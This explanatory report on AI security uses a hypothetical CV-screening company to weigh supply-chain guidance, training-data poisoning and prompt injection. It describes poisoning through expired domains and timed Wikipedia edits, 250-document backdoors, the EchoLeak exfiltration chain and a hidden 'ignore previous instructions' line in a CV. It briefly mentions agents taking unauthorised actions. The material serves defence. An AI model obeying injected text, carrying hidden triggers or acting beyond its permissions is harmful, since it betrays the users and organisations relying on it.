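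### What the official guidance covers

In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries published guidance on the AI supply chain. They say the checks an organisation makes on any new software, system or dataset also apply to AI. They recommend separate management networks with their own authentication, which would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from reaching Ray's dashboard. For models, they recommend safe file formats, a register of approved versions and tests of every new version. They also advise organisations to quarantine and test outside data, since a supplier's data may already be poisoned.

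Their advice fits the LiteLLM case less well. They recommend checking software against hashes and signatures, but acknowledge in their advice on data that such checks only show that a copy matches its source. On 24 March PyPI itself was distributing the malicious package, so a hash from PyPI would have matched it. Their software advice includes keeping packages up to date, but does not include a waiting period before installing new releases.

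NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) adds tasks for AI model developers to NIST's general framework for secure development. Developers should protect training data and model weights from unauthorised access and changes, check the integrity of data before training on it, and verify and scan models they obtain from others. Under the general framework, developers should already separate and protect their build environments. LiteLLM's shared environment did not meet that standard, and the company has since begun to split it into isolated parts.

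SP 800-218A does not cover deployment or operation, so it applies to a Ray cluster that trains a model but not to one that only runs a finished model for users. The company would need its ordinary operating controls for the second cluster.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, with their versions and suppliers. When a component turns out to be malicious or faulty, an organisation can search its lists instead of every machine. Such a list would have been useful in the LiteLLM case, because other packages, including frameworks for building AI agents, install LiteLLM automatically, so some affected organisations may not have known they had it.

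An AI bill of materials adds the model and its data. For the CV screener, the two lists might include:

| Part | Software bill of materials | What an AI version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | LiteLLM 1.82.6, its source and hash | Nothing |
| Model | File name, version and hash | Publisher, original model, later training, test results, known limitations |
| Training records | Usually nothing | Source, dates covered, changes made, hash of the copy used |

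The last row would help after a poisoning attack, when the company needs to know which copy of the records each version of the model was trained on. The company can fill in that row for its own hiring records, but the publisher of the original model may not disclose what data it used. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to require both kinds of list from suppliers, though it describes the AI lists as still emerging.

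A bill of materials usually lists a product's components but not the tools used to build it. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy only to scan their code, so a list of LiteLLM's components would not have included Trivy. The entries in a bill of materials can also be wrong, so the company still has to compare the hashes and test the model.

### How often attackers use ordinary weaknesses

Most of the documented incidents involve ordinary weaknesses, but nobody has a representative count. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, which Polemi and Praça cite, is one of the few surveys of people who build these systems. Its figures for evasion and poisoning are based on about three and two of 139 respondents, respectively, so a few different answers could have doubled either figure.

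Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). They asked how people use AI at work and compared the answers with the six kinds of attack that researchers study most. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely get. These findings do not show how often attacks occur.

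The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* from IBM, which sells security services, covers 600 organisations that had all suffered some kind of breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The most common route was the supply chain, through compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs. The 13% overstates the risk to an average organisation because the sample includes only organisations that had been breached. The 97% is based on only about 78 organisations, and many that had no AI breach may lack the same controls.

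The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which several organisations had been victims of data poisoning. It gives no sample size or rate, so its report does not show how common such attacks are.

Security companies can observe attackers more directly. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft investigated on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM servers, in which intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Wiz set up decoy servers and saw both activities, along with prompt injection, according to *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). Decoys will tend to overstate the share of ordinary attacks, because they mainly attract people who scan the internet for easy targets, and an attacker who alters a public dataset never needs to connect to one.

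Many AI services are easy targets. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a scan by Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet, of which only 2% asked for a login at the web-server level. The scan did not measure how many had been broken into, and some of the others may ask for a password later or may be public on purpose. Mysterium also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells a product for private connections.

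## Poisoned training data

An attacker can change a model's behaviour without breaking into the company that trains it. Large models learn from billions of web pages and images, far more than anyone can check by hand, and strangers control most of them. For years, research on data poisoning simply assumed that an attacker could get altered examples into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways to do it.

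### Buying expired web addresses

Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, the maintainers of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then, some website owners have stopped paying for their domain names. Anyone can buy one of these names and serve a different picture from the old address, and the dataset will still pair it with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

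"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates the cost of poisoning ten datasets by buying expired domains that host their images. For each dataset, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million listed in LAION-400M. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost under $1,000 in total.

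To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one, returned only error messages and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

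Published hashes stop this attack. The maintainer computes a hash of each image when first collecting it and publishes the hash beside the image's address. The user's download program hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. Six of the datasets have since added hashes.

Checking images against hashes also rejects those that have changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would therefore discard about 60% of the surviving images, most of them presumably harmless. A fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep them, but attackers can craft a poisoned image to match it. Users also have to run the check. Two older face datasets came with hashes,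 but most of the popular download scripts ignored them.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second attack exploits datasets copied from a changing website at known times. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when the page was copied. The English Wikipedia makes its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Using earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes.

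"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The researchers made no edits to test this, and their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's rate limits and bans on abusive users, so a real attacker would probably manage less.

Hashes don't help here because the snapshot is the first fixed version, so its hash would cover the malicious edit too. More time for review does help. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply its moderators' corrections before release. The researchers estimate that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators undo from 50% to 90%. Edits too subtle for moderators to notice would still get through.

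Most web pages have no moderators and no trusted original to compare with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attacker could get a comment on a randomly chosen page into a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced these with poisoned text in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual language and quality filters:

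0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one page in 750, which is probably an overestimate because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could make feasible.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison. The study tested this by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion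 and 13 billion parameters (the learned weights).

The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen at random. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

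With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned share was

share = (250 × 1,680) / (20 × number of parameters)

The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the text, the share that earlier work assumed.

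| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The CV company does this with its hiring records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack worked.

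The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. It also did not test complicated behaviours or compare defences, and its largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was small next to the leading models.

### Later tests of the finding

The follow-up paper *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addressed two of these gaps. It tested whether poisoned training data could make an AI agent that runs commands on a computer download and run an attacker's program. The researchers poisoned only the first stage of training, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about half a million documents, the backdoor survived the clean stages that followed. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had 32 attempts at each request. It issued the malicious command at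 least once for 92.7% of requests that mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. 250 documents are therefore not always enough, and an attacker who wants a harder behaviour to survive clean training needs many more. The larger model was not safer in this test. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests to a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 20.8% of requests to one with 1.7 billion, even though the poison made up a smaller share of the larger model's data. Each of these two percentages comes from a single run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied widely.

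Graf and colleagues found a different pattern when they used poison that made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. It is still unclear which planted behaviours become more durable as models get larger.

Adding clean data can weaken the effect of poisoned data in some conditions. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that clean examples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones once a training batch (the group of examples a model learns from in one step) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the planted behaviour still reached rates of 42% to 62% despite the addition of up to 400,000 clean ones.

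The percentage of poisoned data also matters if the attacker only wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how well models predicted clean text and found that they got worse as the poisoned share of the data grew. For a company assessing its risk, the percentage is a better guide to overall quality than the number of bad records, which is more useful for judging the risk of hidden triggers.

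### The 2025 guidance on data security

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. Most of NSA and partner agencies' *AI Data Security* (2025) would suit any sensitive records. The CV company could apply its main measures as follows:

- **Hashes.** The company hashes its training records when it stores them and checks the hashes again before each training run.
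- **Digital signatures.** An intruder who can alter a file can often replace the hash stored beside it. To prevent this, the signer uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The guidance asks for a signature on the original data and another from each person who later revises it.
- **Provenance.** A signed log records where each item came from and every change to it. People can add entries but cannot quietly rewrite old ones. If the database fails its check before a training run, the company should abort the run and audit the data.
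- **Access control.** The company restricts access according to how sensitive the data is. A system's outputs should normally have the same classification as its inputs, so the screener's summaries need as much protection as the CVs.
- **Secure storage and deletion.** The company encrypts the records, keeps them on certified devices and wipes those devices before reusing or discarding them.

Established deletion practice applies only partly to AI. Wiping a disk does not remove the traces of an applicant's CV that a model may have kept from training, so the company might also have to retrain the model without that record. Deletion also conflicts somewhat with keeping a log that nobody can erase, which the agencies recommend where feasible, though they accept that organisations may need to delete old material.

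The guidance suggests adding clean training data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues undermined this advice by showing that 250 poisoned documents could remain effective among hundreds of billions of clean tokens. More clean data may still help when poison is very scarce, as *Homeopathic Learning* found, but the company could rely on this only if it knew roughly how much poison it had.

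### What a signature on hiring records proves

Suppose the company exports 20,000 past applications with the recruiters' ratings and signs the file on 1 March. On 20 March an intruder changes 300 of the ratings. The check before training on 10 April detects the change because the file's hash no longer matches the signed one.

Now suppose there was no intruder, but a coaching agency had been paying one recruiter. For two years, the agency's clients put the same odd phrase in their CVs, "certified in applied workplace synthesis", and the recruiter rated them highly. The ratings were dishonest before anyone signed the file, so on 10 April the hashes match and the signature is valid, but the model may still learn to reward the phrase. Unlike an applicant who hides instructions in a new CV, the agency has changed the model itself, so the phrase could keep working for anyone who learns of it.

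A hash or signature proves that data has not changed since signing, but not that it was trustworthy to begin with. The agencies make a similar point about content credentials, signed labels that show who made a photo or document and how they edited it. The labels give context but cannot prove that the content is true.

The same limit applies to the model the company downloaded, because a matching hash gives no information about the web pages the publisher trained it on.

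Provenance is more useful than a hash in the case of the dishonest recruiter because it connects each rating to the account that entered it. Once the company suspects the recruiter, it can find and remove all of that person's ratings, then retrain the model. But the log doesn't give the company a reason to suspect the recruiter.

Signatures also depend on sound algorithms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are of the quantum-resistant type that the 2025 guidance already recommends for signing training data.

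### Checking sources, records and the trained model

The company therefore needs to check whether anyone falsified the data when it was first recorded. It can start by vetting its sources. For its own records, this means asking who could have entered false information and what they would gain. It could compare the applicants marked as hired with the payroll, which would expose invented hires. It could also ask a second recruiter to rate a sample of old CVs without seeing the first rating, though inflated ratings are harder to catch because no independent record shows the right rating.

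The agencies recommend asking suppliers of outside data and models to certify that these contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate covers only the problems the supplier has noticed. Choosing reputable websites also gives limited protection, because the comments that Graf and colleagues studied appear on other people's legitimate pages. The agencies advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data not to use it. The CV company can follow that advice for its own training records, but the publisher of its language model very probably used web-crawled data already.

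Anomaly checks look for records that differ from the rest or form suspicious patterns. A check might flag a strange phrase that appears in forty CVs, all rated highly by the same recruiter. Random gibberish is also fairly easy to spot. But Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary technical documents, such as a note describing a routine software fix. Graf and colleagues tested cleaning the training text by having a language model rewrite it, which removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

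A filter also has to catch nearly all poisoned documents when a small number is enough to poison the model. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and the filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. A stricter filter could remove the CV company's records of people who changed careers or trained abroad, because their CVs are unusual too. The model would then have less data about applicants like them.

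The trained model is the final place to look for poisoning, but ordinary accuracy tests reveal little about a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, and never issued the malicious command on a standard set of harmless requests. A tester who guesses a trigger almost correctly may also miss the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when given strings similar to the trigger.

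Unlike a tester who sees only the finished model, the company has the fine-tuning records. It could collect phrases that are unusually common in highly rated CVs, insert each into weak test CVs and see whether the scores jump. This test would have a good chance of finding "certified in applied workplace synthesis". It could easily miss a trigger that combines several features, and it would not cover triggers planted in the original model's training data, which the company has never seen.

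Monitoring the model in use can also miss a backdoor. The agencies suggest that gradual changes in a system's performance usually come from changing inputs, while abrupt changes are more likely to mean an attack. But a backdoor may cause no visible change until somebody uses the trigger, and then only on the few inputs that contain it.

Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a model can do. An agent can run in an isolated environment with few permissions and ask a person before taking risky actions. The CV screener takes no such actions, so the nearest equivalent is a recruiter who reads the CV as well as the score. That recruiter might notice a highly ranked applicant is weak, but would not see the good applicants the model had ranked too low. The company would have to review a sample of low-scoring CVs to find them.

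## Prompt injection and the limits of established remedies

An applicant can influence the CV screener without access to its training data by writing instructions into a CV. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, uses almost the same system as an example. A recruiter's software sends a language model instructions to score whether a CV meets the company's requirements, followed by the CV itself. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the line is in white type on a white page, the recruiter won't see it, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it.

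This is prompt injection, which Carroll and Curry tried without success on the McDonald's chatbot. Specialists call the CV version indirect because the attacker supplies a document that the system later processes, instead of typing to the model. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old and has a dependable remedy. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar remedy for language models.

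### Why the remedy works for databases

SQL is the language in which programs send requests to many databases. Suppose the company's website finds an applicant's record by pasting whatever a visitor types into a request:

`SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'Okafor'`

A visitor could type `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a surname. The quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the rest becomes a condition that is always true:

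`SELECT * FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The database now returns every applicant. The visitor was supposed to supply data, and the database executed part of it as an instruction.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because the developer writes the request with a gap in it, and the program sends the visitor's entry separately.

| Stage | Parameterised query | Prompt to a language model |
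|---|---|---|
| What the program sends | A request with a gap, plus the applicant's entry as a separate value | One text containing the company's instructions and the CV |
| What happens first | The database works out the structure of the request | The software splits the whole text into tokens |
| What happens to the applicant's text | It fills the gap as a value, and the database never reads it as SQL | It helps to determine the next token, as the company's instructions do |
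| What a hostile entry achieves | The database looks for a person with a very odd surname and finds nobody | The score may change |

Developers can put markers around the CV to show the model where it begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make a model likely, but not certain, to follow them, whereas the database cannot depart from the structure it has already fixed.

Even if someone invented a perfect marker, the screener would still differ from the database because it has to interpret the text it receives. The database only has to compare the entry with the surnames it holds, but screening works only if the CV can affect the score.

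### The NCSC's argument

David C's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far.
2. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to put the developer's instructions first all try to lay that distinction over a technology that lacks it. They can make attacks less likely to succeed, but there is a good chance that nothing will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.
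3. Developers should therefore think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with more privileges than the attacker, who tricks it into using them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but not a language model.
4. What they can do is reduce the likelihood and the impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the residual risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

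The practical advice that follows, which David C links to an ETSI baseline standard, is to teach developers about prompt injection, limit what the system can do, make attacks harder and monitor for them.

For current models, the evidence for step 1 is strong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements in which models did not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced one. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a theorem about models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation, as today's language models do.

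The theorem covers one design and doesn't rule out others, and the same paper proposes separate channels for instructions and data. Its precedent is the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program too much data and the excess runs as code. Processor makers responded by marking some memory as data only. Attackers found ways round that and several later defences, but together the defences made attacks much harder. That took about three decades. So "never" is too strong for language models in general, and David C doesn't quite claim it, but a company buying a screener this year has to assume that there is no boundary between instructions and data.

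### How well defences inside the model hold

Step 2 is harder to assess, because a model without a guaranteed boundary might still resist nearly every attack. Early tests of defences often used static attacks, which are fixed sets of malicious texts. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the text until an attack works. According to the summary of the research in *CARI* (2026), defences that look effective against static attacks may still fail against adaptive ones. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways.

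Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI updated its card in August 2026 with results from attacks that another of its models had generated. Attacks from the user succeeded against the Sol version of GPT-5.6 about 0.05% of the time. The CV screener faces attacks placed in material that an agent processes, such as an email or an uploaded file. These succeeded at average rates between 2.94% and 3.77% against the three versions of GPT-5.6.

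The success of prompt injection can depend more on the setting and the number of attempts than on the model. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

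Later models have improved at resisting prompt injection. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included.

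These percentages give a sense of scale, but they are not the chance that a particular company will suffer an attack, and the two developers' tests are too different to compare. If the screener resisted as well as the best version of GPT-5.6, and 100 applicants hid instructions as skilful as the test's in their CVs, about three would succeed. The company's model may do worse because it is a fine-tuned copy of a model that anyone can download. An applicant who found out which one could test instructions on it as often as they liked.

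The evidence therefore supports step 2 for now. A parameterised query that let through 3% of attacks would be considered broken, even though that failure rate would be excellent for a spam filter.

### Putting the boundary outside the model

The strongest reply to the NCSC is that the whole system need not be confusable even though the model is. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published a design called CaMeL, which splits the work between two models, as *From Models to Services* (2026) explains. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material but cannot choose tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

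*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. A program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and emails the result to the manager's address. An attacker who plants an instruction in a calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email but cannot change its recipient or add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the entry.

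*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a boundary. It tested FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that labels every piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it. Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One policy blocks a bank transfer if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to make it.

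The team used a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks, and combined them with 36 attackers' goals. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. With policy checks on, no attack got through, either for FIDES or for the ordinary agent. The checks therefore provided the protection. What FIDES added was to win back some of the usefulness that the checks had taken away, as the percentages of tasks completed without an attack show:

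| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling the stored data. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models may narrow the gap further, but part of it is by design, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks exist to prevent.

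A separate study, *DefenseComposer* (2026), also found substantial drawbacks to CaMeL, which completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks and used 4.86 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Combining defences did not solve the problem, as a stack of four stopped every attack in the same study but completed only 5.0% of the tasks.

These results qualify step 3. Although developers cannot repair the model, they can often repair the deputy, the system that turns the model's output into actions. David C recommends the papers by Debenedetti and by Beurer-Kellner for this purpose, so the two sides disagree less than the word "inherently" suggests. They mainly disagree about how much useful work the system can still do after the repair.

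### What the boundary does for a CV screener

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare designs for a CV screener. In the simplest version, one prompt contains all the CVs, so a hidden instruction in one of them can make the model ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. Their better version gives each CV to a separate run of the model, so a malicious CV can't affect how the model assesses the others. Each run may return only a score or fixed fields such as years of experience, and ordinary code then ranks the candidates.

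A hidden instruction in a CV can still raise that CV's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat this as tolerable because a candidate could achieve the same with a particularly good-looking CV. That comparison is a little generous to the design, because an interviewer can see and check a false claim about a degree, but a hidden instruction can raise the score of a CV in which every statement is true.

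Summaries are harder to protect than scores, because free text can carry an attacker's words to the recruiter or to another model. The suggested remedy is a template sentence written by a model that never sees a CV. Code then fills in the numbers that separate model runs have extracted. This makes the summaries duller, and an instruction hidden in a CV can still make a run report ten years of experience instead of two.

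David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once a model has processed text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An email assistant can follow this rule by losing access to its tools when it opens a stranger's message. The CV screener cannot follow it fully, because the company bought it to score applicants. No applicant may set their own score, so under the rule a model that has read the applicant's CV should not set it either.

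For an agent, the dangerous part of an attack is usually an action, which code outside the model can block. The screener instead outputs a judgement, and no fixed check can tell whether an attack influenced a score of 85. FIDES also leaves this gap. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted these after examining them. The kinds of case they discounted included attacks that changed some text without affecting the agent's actions or leaking anything, but in a hiring system the changed text may be all of the harm.

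The company can easily remove some attacks. For instance, it could turn each CV into an image and extract the text from that, so that the model reads roughly what a recruiter would see. This would remove most white text, although a candidate could still write a visible sentence designed to sway the model. Step 4 applies to the attacks that remain. Using the score to decide which CVs a recruiter reads first may be acceptable if the recruiter also samples the low-scoring ones. The company should probably not send invitations and rejections based on the score alone.

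### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details in June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers, so the evidence comes from a working demonstration.

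Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee never has to open the email or click on anything. The attack could expose anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including emails and internal files.

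Three controls failed in turn. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email because of its businesslike wording. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognised only some ways of writing a link. The third control, a conventional list of approved web addresses, blocked direct contact with the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and the attack went through that service.

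Other ordinary limits still worked. Copilot had only the employee's access rights, so the attacker could not reach files closed to that employee. Copilot also could not send emails by itself, so the attacker had to get the data out through an image. Neither limit prevented the leak, and access rights would have restricted it much less for an executive than for a trainee.

Reddy and Gujral match each stage of the attack to existing entries in NIST's catalogue, such as least privilege, control of information flows and protection of the system's boundary. The established categories were therefore adequate, and the problem was how the product applied them. It combined outside email and internal files in one prompt, with no fixed barrier between the answer and the internet. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, identifies three ingredients that the attack shares with a dozen earlier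 ones: private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft.

Among other measures, Reddy and Gujral recommend tagging outside content and telling the model not to obey it. Later measurements suggest that tags should at most supplement other defences. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tested for leaks between separate customers of one system and found that fixed authorisation controls closed the leak it measured, while marking text as data left much of it open. Microsoft reportedly added an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This is a real barrier, but it also prevents Copilot from giving answers that depend on those messages.

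### The old principles that survive

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to fit AI agents into their existing security model and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Much of that security model remains effective against prompt injection because it never depended on the AI model correctly identifying the source of its input.

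Least privilege limits the damage a prompt injection can do. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can use, and to ask what the worst result would be. If the screener can write only to the score field of the CV it is reading, the worst result is one wrong score. If it has the recruiter's full account, an attacker could do anything that account allows.

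A separate identity for each agent makes those limits enforceable. When an agent uses a recruiter's login, the database cannot apply different rules to the agent and the recruiter, and the log records the agent's actions under the recruiter's name. If the agent has its own account, the company can also cut off its access without locking out the recruiter.

Fixed checks on actions are the closest equivalent to a parameterised query. If the screener were allowed to email candidates, ordinary code could require each message to use an approved template and go only to the address on the application form. Nothing written in a CV could change those checks, but the code could still contain mistakes, as Microsoft's list of approved addresses did.

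Logging does not stop an attack, but attackers usually need several attempts, and David C points out that failed tool requests can reveal them early. The log needs to include the model's inputs as well as its answers, as EchoLeak shows. The email in that attack instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the answer alone would have given an employee no sign that the email was involved.

### Matching the controls to the agent

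Few organisations need all of these controls at full strength. On 20 August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on how to choose among them, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. The advice therefore covers agents that go wrong by themselves as well as agents under attack. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organisation should decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it will accept before selecting controls. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, adds that organisations should keep checking whether the agent's autonomy is still proportionate.

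The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no outside connection and uses a model on the organisation's own machines. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. Human oversight ranges from approving each action beforehand, through watching and intervening, to leaving the agent alone. At every level, the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, with credentials that expire as soon as is practical. It also wants a way to halt the agent at once, which may mean cutting its network access as well as stopping the program.

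The CV company might apply the advice to three versions of its system like this:

| Version | Worst likely result of an injected CV | Controls in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Scores CVs for a recruiter | A weak candidate gets an interview | No outside connection; one run per CV; recruiter reads the CV and samples low scores |
| Also emails candidates and books interviews | Applicants' data goes to a stranger | Own account; fixed templates and recipients; connections only to the mail and calendar servers; recruiter approves each batch |
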